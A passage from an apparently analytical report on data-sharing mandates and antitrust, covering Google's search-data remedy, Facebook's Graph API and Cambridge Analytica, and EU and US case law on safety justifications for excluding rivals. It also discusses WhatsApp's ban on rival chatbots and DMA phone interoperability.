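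Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing during its appeal. It argued that users had an interest in what happened to their queries, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Mehta refused in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the possible harm. He left Google free to ask again, and it will have a stronger case once the plaintiffs have chosen the safeguards and it is clear what data would leave Google's servers.

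The appeal also covers whether AI companies should benefit. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) defends both the data sharing and Mehta's decision to include some generative AI products. Microsoft, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo, all likely recipients of the data, have filed their own briefs.

### Why chatbot conversations are harder

A person may search for "divorce lawyer ghent cost" and then tell a chatbot about the affair, the children and the money. Rivals would value such conversations, but the Commission has so far required Google to share very little of this material. Google must share only the first query in each session of AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The Commission regards Google's chatbot Gemini as another way to access Google Search, but it left the sharing of Gemini's data to further talks.

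The five steps would not work well on conversations. Suppose each word has an independent 1% chance of being too rare to share. A five-word search then passes the rare-term test about 95% of the time, but a 300-word message passes only about 5% of the time. The length limit would delete the message anyway. If Google relaxed both limits enough to keep it, the message might mention a job, a town, an illness and a family quarrel, which together could identify its author as surely as AOL's numbers identified its users. Splitting the conversation into separate messages would protect people better, but a rival could not use a message like "make the second paragraph less angry" without seeing that paragraph.

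Language models also reduce the work needed to identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested a system that extracted clues from pseudonymous text, searched for likely matches and compared the best candidates. In one test, it found up to 68% of the people it was looking for, with 90% of its matches correct. Older methods found almost none. The researchers also identified some people from their interviews with a chatbot. Most of the tests used public posts or profiles, so the rate for private conversations could be higher or lower. But a conversation usually contains far more clues than a search query, and an attacker no longer needs to spend hours reading each conversation.

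The contracts would also have to change. The training ban keeps people's searches out of general-purpose models, but a rival would want another company's chatbot conversations mainly for training. A model trained on those conversations might memorise some of them, and deleting the original files after 13 months would not remove them from the model.

No competition authority appears to have ordered a company to give its users' conversations to rivals, but a court has ordered disclosure in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

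The publishers' lawyers and experts were to examine the conversations under a confidentiality order to find out how ChatGPT had used news articles. That is much less risky than giving the same files to several competitors for years. Even so, the users had no practical way to exclude their conversations.

A competition authority could avoid some of these problems by letting rivals send their software to the data. For example, a rival could submit a model to a secure environment run by an independent body, which would test it on real conversations and return only the scores. The rival would learn where its model performed badly without reading anyone's messages, though it would gain less than from training on them. The independent body would also have to prevent the rival from using thousands of carefully designed tests to extract the text. Users could also choose to give a new chatbot a copy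 of their own conversations, but these may contain information about a spouse, friend or patient who would not want it shared.

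## What Facebook's open interface and its closure showed

From 2010, Facebook let people who installed outside apps share their friends' information along with their own. One quiz app, installed by about 270,000 people, collected data on up to 87 million. This supports the view that access remedies endanger privacy. But Facebook also used its control of the interface to hold back competitors, which supports the view that concentration is the greater danger.

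### How an app reached a user's friends

In April 2010, Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, the interface through which apps requested data from Facebook. If a user installed an app and agreed to Facebook's permission request, the app could also collect data about friends who had not installed it, without anyone asking them. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of information that apps could collect about a friend, including photos, relationships and work history.

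Even if Carla restricted her posts to friends, her friends' apps could still get them. A separate setting controlled what those apps could see, and it was on a page mostly about the apps she used herself. By default, it shared nearly everything except her religious and political views and whom she was interested in dating. Very few users changed it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already objected to this arrangement, charging that Facebook's privacy settings deceived people. Facebook settled in 2012, and the resulting order forbade it to misrepresent how much control people had over their privacy. Facebook added a warning about apps to its privacy page, then removed it about four months after the order took effect.

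### What Facebook knew and checked

Developers got access by ticking a box to accept Facebook's rules. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check the policy's contents. Its platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012.

By August 2013 Facebook had decided internally to end apps' access to friends' data. An audit the next month found that one app had made more than 450 million requests in 30 days, about 33 per monthly user. One employee was surprised that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had earlier written in an email that he couldn't think of a case where data had leaked between developers and "caused a real issue for us", according to VentureBeat's *Internal documents imply Facebook whitelisted apps for more data access* (2018). Whether a leak caused problems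 for Facebook is a poor test of privacy, because a leak can harm users without harming the company.

Facebook announced the change on 30 April 2014. New apps lost access to friends' data immediately, but existing apps kept it until 30 April 2015. More than two dozen developers privately kept some access after that, a few of them until June 2018.

Much of this account comes from government allegations, which Facebook settled without a trial, but the complaint quotes Facebook's own documents on several of the most important points.

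### Cambridge Analytica

The one-year grace period mattered a lot because Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had an app that could collect friends' data. Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's decision in the case, that this made Kogan an appealing partner for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections signed a contract with Kogan's company in June 2014, five weeks after Facebook announced the change.

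The project worked in four steps:

1. A survey firm paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and let the app collect their Facebook data. Half initially refused to share the data, so the app began promising not to take their names or anything else that identified them. It took their Facebook ID numbers anyway.
2. Kogan used their answers, and the public pages they had "liked", to train a model that predicted personality from likes alone.
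3. He applied the model to their friends, who had answered no questions.
4. The partners matched the results to US voter records.

Phillips puts the total at 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and 50 to 65 million friends. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) gave Facebook's upper estimate of 87 million people. At that figure, each installation exposed about 320 people on average.

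When Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed on the data, it removed his app and asked everyone involved to certify that they had deleted their copies. In March 2018, after reports that some copies survived, Grewal (2018) denied in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that there had been a data breach, saying that nobody had hacked Facebook and that "everyone involved gave their consent". But the app had misled the people who took the quiz, and most of their friends had never heard of the app.

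The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 31 servers and 42 laptops and other computers. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported finding data in several places, including private Gmail accounts. Cambridge Analytica's staff were unsure whether their deletions had worked.

The ICO found that the company had mostly used common, freely available software to analyse the data, and had probably exaggerated its claim to hold 5,000 facts on each of 230 million American adults. Its predictions were likely to be much less accurate for people outside the training data, and some employees doubted them too. The Facebook data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because Kogan had supplied records of US voters. The ICO suspected that some of the data had informed advertising in the 2016 US presidential election, but couldn't establish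 which data any campaign had used.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that some Brexit supporters presented this limited letter as a general acquittal. The letter does not show that the data were harmless, but it gives little reason to think they decided an election. The case is much better evidence that people lost control of their information, which was a harm even if the predictions were useless.

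In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating the 2012 order. The new order also required a comprehensive data-security programme and reduced Zuckerberg's influence over the company's data practices, according to DLA Piper's *FTC unfriends Facebook* (2019). The company is still disputing who supervises the settlement, and has told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

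### Who lost access and who kept it

On 24 January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos that let users find their Facebook friends. That day a Facebook vice president, Justin Osofsky, proposed cutting off Vine's access to friends' data, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The exchange, in Business Insider's *Emails show Mark Zuckerberg personally approved Facebook's decision*, includes a description of what Vine did but no privacy concern. Millions of other apps kept the same kind of access for two more years.

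The emails came from a lawsuit against Facebook by the developer Six4Three, and a UK parliamentary committee published them in December 2018. According to the security company Sophos, Facebook gave special access to companies including Netflix, Airbnb, Lyft and the dating service Badoo, and refused it to others, including Ticketmaster. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, concluded that some businesses failed because Facebook cut off their access. Not every such failure was a loss to the public, since Six4Three's own app searched for photos of users' friends in swimwear.

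Money also affected these decisions. In 2013 Facebook considered ending data access for apps that spent less than $250,000 on its mobile advertising, while only asking bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data. Facebook replied that it had "never sold people's data", according to RNZ's *Documents show Facebook gave preferential data access to certain companies*. That may be literally true, but an app's advertising spending has nothing to do with the safety of its users' friends.

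### The interface claims in court

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020. Most of the case concerned Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but the FTC also challenged its policy of denying competing apps access to the interface. The FTC argued that the policy was an unlawful refusal to deal and deterred other apps from becoming competitors. Facebook (2021) replied that antitrust law did not entitle competitors to unrestricted use of its platform.

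In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) dismissed the complaint. He ruled that even if the FTC could prove that Facebook was a monopolist, its general policy of refusing competitors was lawful. Skadden's *Facebook Rulings Are a Setback for Antitrust Regulators but May Spur Amendments* (2021) explains that under the test he applied, a monopolist may refuse to deal with rivals unless the only conceivable reason is to give up profit now to earn more later by excluding them. A company with any plausible privacy reason could probably pass that test, whatever its managers' actual motives.

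Withdrawing access that a competitor already had, as with Vine, might have been unlawful. But the cut-offs in the complaint had all happened by 2013, according to A&O Shearman's *Dual Facebook Enforcement Actions Dismissed In District Of Columbia*. The FTC can seek an injunction only against a current or imminent violation, so it had sued years too late to get one over the cut-offs. In January 2022 Boasberg let an amended complaint proceed on the two purchases but not on the interface policy, which Facebook had dropped in December 2018.

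After a trial in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Boasberg ruled for the company, now called Meta, in November 2025. He decided only that it had no monopoly, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. He found that viewing friends' content made up just 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. The FTC has appealed, and pressed its case again in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The appeal concerns the purchases, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*, so even an FTC victory would probably not revive the interface claims.

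As a result, no court has decided whether privacy justified any of the cut-offs, or how much they harmed competition. TikTok's success suggests that a rival could grow without Facebook's friend data. It reached the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. But TikTok chooses videos by users' interests, so it had less need to know who their friends were. Its growth is weak evidence of whether a service built around friends, as Facebook was, could have succeeded without the interface.

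### Privacy as a reason to close further

Facebook restricted access much more widely in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Apps could no longer read the guest lists of events or the member lists of groups, and they needed Facebook's approval to read users' photos, posts and likes. Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the events interface had helped people add events to calendar and ticketing apps. But the events also contained information about other guests, so Facebook had a real privacy reason to restrict access to them.

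Facebook's privacy justification was more doubtful in its dispute with New York University. Researchers there asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to this, and that the company was acting under the privacy programme required by its FTC order. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers.

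Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. A Facebook spokesperson acknowledged that the order had not forced the company to disable the accounts.

Facebook had some reason to be wary of academics who collected data through volunteers, since Kogan had done so. But Ad Observer studied Facebook's advertising, the source of nearly all its revenue, and outsiders could inspect the tool's code. The dispute shows how a company can use a privacy order as a reason to avoid scrutiny. Regulators could make this harder by stating in the order which kinds of research access it permits.

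### What a mandate with conditions would change

Facebook opened its interface voluntarily, to almost anyone. It generally didn't vet developers first, and it later audited only some of their apps. Conditional access, of the kind the European Commission has ordered for Google's search data, is very different:

| | Facebook's first interface | EU search-data decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Any developer who accepted the rules | Search engines and chatbots that meet set criteria |
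| Data | Named profiles, including those of friends | Searches without account names or device identifiers |
| Check before access | A working link to a privacy policy | A security and privacy audit |
| Later checks | Audits of some apps, but mostly action after Facebook heard of a violation | An audit within six months, then one every year |

The first column describes what happened, and the second describes rules that nobody has yet tested in practice. It is still useful to ask which conditions would have stopped Kogan.

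An identity check probably would not have caught him, because he worked at a famous university and had collaborated with Facebook before. A review of his purpose did lead Facebook to refuse him in May 2014, when he asked to keep his extended access after the old interface closed and his plans broke its rules. But Facebook let his app keep collecting friends' data until that interface closed. Conditions on access therefore need to cover existing recipients as well as new ones.

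Limits on use were not enough either. Facebook already forbade developers to sell or transfer the data, but it acted against Kogan only after finding out that he had. An auditor who inspected his company's accounts could have found the contract with SCL and more than $500,000 in project funding. But Facebook could not have audited every developer. Checking 36 million apps at one day each would have occupied about 160,000 people for a year. Audits are feasible only if a mandate has far fewer recipients.

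The most effective safeguard would have been a narrower interface. If the app had collected data only from people who installed it, it would have reached 270,000 people instead of 87 million. The second version of the Graph API came close to this while still letting an app see which of a user's friends also used the app. That would have been enough for Vine's friend-finding feature, without giving Vine anyone's work history.

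The 2012 order required an outside professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years. According to the US Department of Justice, Facebook never told the assessor that it was more lenient with developers who broke its rules if they were valuable to it. Auditors of rivals that receive data under a mandate may miss similar practices if they rely on what managers choose to disclose.

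A mandate would also change the platform's incentives. Facebook was lenient with developers who brought it advertising or data, and strict with competitors. A company that must serve its rivals gains little from leniency, so it may watch them more closely, but it also has more reason to exaggerate their violations. Someone else therefore needs to decide whether to cut them off permanently. That decision takes time, whereas Facebook was able to close its event guest lists in a day. A mandate should let the platform suspend access immediately when it finds a serious leak, with a quick review to restore access if the platform was using the leak as an excuse.

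The comparison with search data is also limited because a search engine can learn from queries without knowing who typed them, but a rival social network has to know which Carla is Ben's friend. Removing names would defeat the purpose of sharing the data, so a mandate for social networks would have to rely much more on Carla's consent.

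## How courts test safety and security reasons for excluding rivals

A dominant company that shuts out a competitor can usually name some real risk, as Facebook could with the data of users' friends. A court then has to decide whether the risk justified the exclusion. European and American courts ask similar questions, but they differ on which side must prove the answers, and American courts often dismiss the case before reaching those questions.

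### The European test

In the EU, a dominant firm that excludes rivals breaks Article 102 unless it has an objective justification. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 3 September, a firm that relies on safety or security must show four things:

1. It has a legitimate aim. Protecting the security of its own service qualifies. A public aim such as product safety can qualify too, if it comes from legislation, official guidance or an impartial technical standard.
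2. Excluding the rival is necessary to achieve that aim.
3. No measure that restricts competition less would achieve it.
4. The harm to competition is proportionate to the aim.

Suppose a dominant phone maker permanently bans a rival's payment app because the app leaked card numbers. Protecting customers' cards is a legitimate aim, and blocking the app may be necessary while the flaw exists. But if the rival can fix the flaw within a week, the phone maker could block the app only until it is fixed, so the permanent ban fails the third requirement.

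A firm that excludes rivals for safety or security reasons has the burden of proving that those reasons justify the exclusion, since it knows its own reasons best. It needs convincing evidence, and the Commission won't accept "vague, general and theoretical claims".

A firm can also argue that its conduct improves its product, because security is part of a product's quality. This efficiency defence requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that effective competition survives. The defence suits phones better than hazardous AI models. A phone's buyers benefit from the extra security, but most of the people protected when a developer refuses access to a hazardous model are not the developer's customers.

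The guidelines don't bind the courts, and some lawyers dislike them. Freshfields thinks they emphasise the judgments that make enforcement easier. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Commission keeps considerable discretion to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. These complaints are mostly about how the Commission identifies exclusion. Its rules on safety reasons for excluding rivals come largely from court judgments. The two most useful judgments concern nail guns and car dashboards.

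### Hilti's nails

Hilti made nail guns, the cartridges that fire them, and nails. It had 70% to 80% of the market for nails that fitted its guns. To keep out two smaller nail makers, Eurofix and Bauco, it would sell its cartridges only to customers who also bought its nails. Hilti argued that its competitors' nails were unsafe and that it had a legal duty to protect people who used its guns.

In 1991 the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected this defence. The court noted that the UK already had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. It held that a dominant firm may not act on its own to eliminate products it regards, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous.

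Hilti replied that a complaint to the authorities would have hurt its competitors more than its own conduct did. The court was unconvinced, reasoning that the competitors would have lost nothing they were entitled to if the authorities had agreed with Hilti, and that Hilti would have found it hard to keep making the accusation if the authorities had disagreed.

*Hilti* is less helpful to a company that wants access to a hazardous AI model. Hilti was trying to remove other firms' products from the market, whereas an AI developer that refuses access is withholding its own. The judgment also relied on the existence of a competent public authority, but a developer worried about a particular customer may have no authority to ask, or only one that can't decide before the customer needs an answer.

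### Android Auto

Google's Android Auto puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. In September 2018 Enel X, which manages more than 60% of Italy's charging stations for electric vehicles, asked Google to make its JuicePass app work on Android Auto so that drivers could find and reserve a charger from the dashboard. Google refused, saying it had built support only for multimedia and messaging apps. When Enel X asked again that December, Google cited security and the cost of developing a new template, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

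Google's appeal led to a ruling on the law by the EU's highest court, the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). Under the ruling, a dominant platform may refuse access that would compromise its security or integrity, or that is technically impossible for other reasons. Otherwise, it must build the missing template within a reasonable time, and it may charge an appropriate fee. The time allowed depends on the technical difficulty, the staff available and outside constraints such as regulation. If the platform ignores a request, a court can treat that as evidence that it had no good reason to refuse.

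The ruling also made it easier to bring such cases. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment, a firm that built something solely for its own use has to share it only if the company asking can't compete without it and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that company. The Court of Justice held that Google couldn't rely on these conditions, because it had built Android Auto for outside developers to use.

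Italy's Council of State then found in October 2025 that Google had no objective justification, even allowing for the time it needed to develop a template. Conventus Law reports that the judges told the authority to recalculate the fine, counting the violation only up to 5 April 2021, when Google issued the final template. That template, which came 31 months after the first request, is good evidence that Google could give such apps access safely, but it doesn't show that Google could have done so in 2018.

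### When American law requires an explanation

US law generally lets even a monopolist choose whom it deals with. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a competing phone company complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court found no antitrust violation, partly because a telecommunications law already required Verizon to share its network and regulators were supervising how it did so. The Court also doubted that judges were suited to setting the terms on which competitors deal with each other.

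The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had sold a joint ticket for years with the owner of a fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. Turning down that money suggested that it was willing to sacrifice profits to harm the competitor. In *Trinko* the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

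A firm that excludes rivals through agreements has to justify its conduct more fully. Under the rule of reason, courts use a process called burden-shifting. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then explain how the agreement benefits competition, such as by improving a product. If it does, the plaintiff must show that a less restrictive measure could achieve the same benefit.

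Some safety reasons fail at the second step. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that defendants can't argue that competition itself is harmful because Congress had already decided in favour of it. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers. The dentists feared that insurers would use the X-rays to make bad decisions about patients' care.

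This allows safety rules that help buyers. An engineering society could probably require its members to test every bridge design, because clients could still compare engineers' prices. But the society could not ban price comparisons on the ground that clients would choose badly.

### Security in the two Epic cases

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google over their control of phone apps. Apple lets iPhone users in the United States install apps only through its App Store, where its staff review them. In 2023 a federal appeals court accepted that this restriction helped competition, because security and privacy attract some buyers to the iPhone instead of an Android phone. Unlike the engineers, Apple claimed to be offering a better product.

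Epic proposed a less restrictive system based on Apple's Mac computers, which can run apps from outside Apple's store after an automated scan. It lost on this point because it had not shown that the alternative would be virtually as effective without significantly increasing Apple's costs. That standard is hard for an outsider to meet because Apple has most of the information about what its reviewers catch.

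Google did worse, although Android already allowed other app stores. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, partly through its agreements with phone makers and app developers. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows how much weight the jurors gave to Google's security arguments. An appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to distribute competing app stores through its own. Google could take reasonable measures to keep users safe, but if anyone challenged them, it would have to prove that they were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. American and European law are closer on this point than they first appear. In the United States, the party suing has to show that a milder measure would work before a court finds a violation, but after that a judge can put the burden of proof on the company.

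### Where the two systems differ

| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Must a dominant firm deal with a rival? | Sometimes, especially if it built the product for outsiders to use | Rarely, and mainly if it gave up profit to end an earlier arrangement |
| Does protecting strangers count as a reason? | Yes, if the public aim is genuine and objectively defined | Doubtful, unless it also makes the product better for buyers |
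| Who has to prove whether a milder measure would work? | The dominant firm | The party suing |
| Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced? | The dominant firm | The party suing |

The second row matters most for AI because a developer's best reason for refusing access is often that a misused model could hurt people who never bought it. European law clearly allows that argument, but the developer has to prove it. The argument fits poorly under the American rule of reason, although a developer acting alone seldom needs it because there is no general duty to deal.

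The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a separate integrity defence for measures that gatekeepers take to protect their systems, and it also puts the burden of justifying them on the gatekeeper.

### A lab that calls its model too hazardous

Suppose a dominant lab, Alder, has a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Alder gives access only to selected organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos. They include 12 security companies, one of which Alder owns. Birch competes with that subsidiary and asks for access on the same terms. Alder refuses, saying the model is too hazardous to share more widely.

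In Europe, Birch could rely on the Android Auto judgment because Alder already sells the model to outsiders. Birch would not have to prove that it needs the model to compete. If Alder used the model only internally, the stricter *Bronner* conditions would probably apply. Birch might also have to show that it would make something new, because the model is likely to involve intellectual property.

Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim. Alder could strengthen its case by pointing to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It would also have to show that refusing Birch reduces the risk of cyberattacks. If 3,000 employees of the 12 companies already use the model, another 100 at Birch would raise the number of users by about 3%. That increase could still matter if Birch had unusually weak security or suspicious owners, but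 Alder would need evidence of this.

Alder would probably find the third requirement hardest to meet. Instead of refusing, it could run the model on its own servers, keep logs, limit Birch to testing its customers' software and begin with ten named employees. If any of these measures would control the danger as well as a refusal, the refusal is unlawful. Proportionality depends partly on how long the restriction lasts, so a three-month delay while an auditor inspects Birch is much easier to justify than a permanent ban.

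An American court would probably dismiss Birch's claim without asking how dangerous the model is. Alder acted alone, and Birch never had access, so *Aspen Skiing* doesn't help Birch. If Birch had been a paying customer for two years, it would have a better case, but it would probably still lose if Alder had a plausible safety reason.

The result could change if Alder agreed with other labs that none of them would serve Birch. A court might condemn that as a boycott without considering the labs' reasons. If it applied the rule of reason instead, the labs could argue that strict vetting makes their products more trustworthy. After *Professional Engineers*, they could not argue that the world is safer with fewer security companies. Birch would then have to prove, probably using the labs' own test results, that supervised access would work almost as well as exclusion.

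When the evidence is unclear, a European authority could order Alder to share something dangerous. An American court could let Alder favour its own subsidiary without anyone examining the danger.

### Signs of pretext

A judge can test whether a company believed its own safety warning by checking whether it acted accordingly. Hilti did not act as though its competitors' nails were dangerous. The Commission found that it had told its salespeople not to put criticisms of the nails in writing, had never raised its concerns with the competitors, and had failed to take basic precautions to warn people who used its nail guns. The court added that Hilti had no independent studies from the time to show that the nails were dangerous.

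In Alder's case, the most useful document would be a risk assessment that the lab wrote before Birch asked for access. The drug company AstraZeneca withdrew a drug's marketing authorisations, which made it harder for competitors to sell copies, and said it did so because of safety-reporting duties. The General Court disbelieved this explanation in 2010, partly because the company had no internal documents to support it. AstraZeneca had also behaved differently in different countries while giving the same reason.

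Missing records can also count against a company. In *Epic v. Google*, Judge Donato found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats and told jurors they could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

Alder's treatment of its own subsidiary would be just as useful in judging whether its security reason is sincere. If Alder rejects Birch for failing a security audit that the subsidiary passed, the refusal looks honest. But Alder has to explain why common ownership makes the model less dangerous if the subsidiary never took the audit. A court should also ask whether Alder offered Birch any limited access, and whether it reported the danger to a government body that tests models.

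A safety or security reason deserves less trust when a company raises it late. In *Epic v. Apple*, the trial judge suspected Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, of stretching the truth about malware on Macs, because he seemed to have first raised the argument at trial. Apple's later conduct gave her more grounds for doubt. In April 2025 she found that it had deliberately violated her order to let developers direct users to outside payment pages. Apple's staff had discussed making the warning screens for those pages sound scary.

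No single sign is enough to show that a safety objection is a pretext. Suppose that half of all safety objections are pretexts, and that companies fail to contact an authority in 90% of the pretextual cases and 40% of the honest ones. Learning that a company didn't contact an authority then raises the chance of pretext from 50% to 69%. Now suppose that companies exempt their own affiliates in 70% of pretextual cases and 20% of honest ones. If the two signs are independent, finding both raises the chance to 89%. In practice the signs may often occur together, so the second would add less.

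Strong evidence of pretext is a reason to distrust Alder's account and order an independent test, but it isn't enough to justify handing over the model, because Alder could still be right about Birch's security.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The most prominent ongoing AI case concerns WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp Business interface, through which companies exchange messages with customers. After the ban took effect in January 2026, Meta's own assistant was the only one left on the service. In March Meta readmitted its competitors for a fee.

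Meta argued that technical pressures justified excluding rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, and that the fee restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. These arguments concerned capacity and commercial need, so the case doesn't show how the Commission would treat a serious safety objection.

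Heavy traffic can still be a legitimate concern. If one competitor's chatbot costs Meta €1 million a year in extra computing, Meta could charge €1 million or limit the number of messages instead of banning the chatbot. The European Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in published remarks that the actual fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that Meta had given "no convincing justification". But she gave no further details about the fee when she announced the order (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

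On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before the ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the order as only the second use of its interim powers under the current rules. It lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

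The law firm Steptoe points out that a court suspended the Commission's 2001 interim order against the data company IMS Health after only a few months. It thinks the main investigation will depend on whether competing assistants need the interface. But the Commission is treating the interface as something Meta developed for outsiders and had already opened to them. If a court agrees, the Android Auto judgment means the Commission doesn't have to prove that rivals need it. Meta's best answer may be that it built the interface for shops and airlines to message their customers, not for competitors to distribute assistants.

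Meta would probably have won in the United States. *Aspen Skiing* requires some sign that a company gave up profit to hurt a competitor, and Meta had been providing this access for free. The judge who dismissed the claims about Facebook's interface would have let Meta refuse for almost any plausible business reason.

The interim order was fairly safe because rival chatbots had already operated on WhatsApp, and Meta can remove them again if it wins. An interim order to give Birch the weights of Alder's model would be much riskier, because Alder couldn't reliably reverse the transfer if it later won.

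## Do interoperability duties make phones less secure?

A chatbot on WhatsApp receives only the messages people send it. An assistant with deep access to a phone can also listen to the room, read the screen and press buttons in a banking app. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Apple and Google to open such functions to competitors if their own products use them. Both companies object that this will make phones less secure, and both have taken the European Commission to court.

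### What attackers could do with deep access

Phones keep each app in a sandbox, where it can't see or control other apps. An attacker who takes over a game gets the game's data but not the owner's email. An assistant has to reach outside its sandbox, since it can't book a taxi without using the taxi app. In its response to the Commission's draft measures for Android, Apple (2026) describes how criminals already misuse this kind of access.

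Notifications often contain private messages and the one-time codes that banks send to confirm a payment. A dishonest app that can read notifications can steal both.

Running in the background lets an assistant finish a task while the phone is in its owner's pocket, but it also lets spyware work unnoticed. Apple mentions a recording app that captured sound from the microphone every 15 minutes and sent it to a remote server.

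An app with access to the screen can see whatever the owner reads or types. Criminals used Vultur, a trojan (malware disguised as a useful app), to watch victims' screens in real time. An attacker whose app can draw over the screen can also put a fake login page on top of a real banking app. In 2022 one trojan targeted more than 1,000 banking apps this way.

Acting inside other apps is probably the most dangerous kind of access. Criminals used another trojan, SharkBot, to intercept security codes, fill in payment forms and transfer money. Banks have difficulty detecting this because the commands appear to come from the customer.

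Assistants that wait for a spoken command have to listen all the time, and they sometimes respond to the wrong voice. In 2017 Burger King deliberately activated viewers' Google Home speakers with a television advertisement that asked about the Whopper. Accidental recordings become more likely if several assistants are listening on one phone.

These attacks show why criminals want deep access, but not how much danger a DMA duty would add. SharkBot's operators didn't need an interoperability order to misuse Android's accessibility features and distribute the trojan through Google's own app store.

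### What the integrity defence covers

Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the same features of its operating system that its own products use. Under the article's integrity defence, the gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep this access from compromising its operating system, virtual assistant or other features, but it must justify them.

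Article 6(4) covers outside app stores and apps that users download from elsewhere. An app from an outside store normally stays in its sandbox, whereas Article 6(7) can require the gatekeeper to give an app access beyond its sandbox. Yet Article 6(4) gives the gatekeeper more room to protect users. Both articles have an integrity defence, but only Article 6(4) also permits justified settings that help users protect their security, as long as the gatekeeper doesn't switch them on by default.

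The Commission relied on this narrow wording in a 2025 decision about Apple. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission reasoned that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access.

On the Commission's 2025 reading, Apple could block a rival's watch app that corrupts files an iPhone needs to start, because that clearly damages the phone's integrity. But if the app works perfectly and copies every message to a dishonest company, the owner loses her privacy while the operating system stays intact. Apple might have to leave that app to privacy regulators, who usually act after the messages have been copied.

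A broader defence would be easier to abuse, though. The Commission told Apple that it couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust them, since nobody outside Apple can check whether Apple trusts them. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None* lists the conditions the Commission set for any integrity measure. The measure must be strictly necessary, proportionate, transparent and non-discriminatory. Apple must also apply it to its own services, allow outsiders to verify it, and give the Commission at least four weeks' notice.

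### Apple's dispute with the Commission

The Commission issued two specification decisions to Apple in March 2025. One covers products that connect to iPhones, such as watches, headphones and virtual reality headsets. It requires Apple to help competitors' products display notifications, pair with the phone and transfer data quickly. The other decision governs how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

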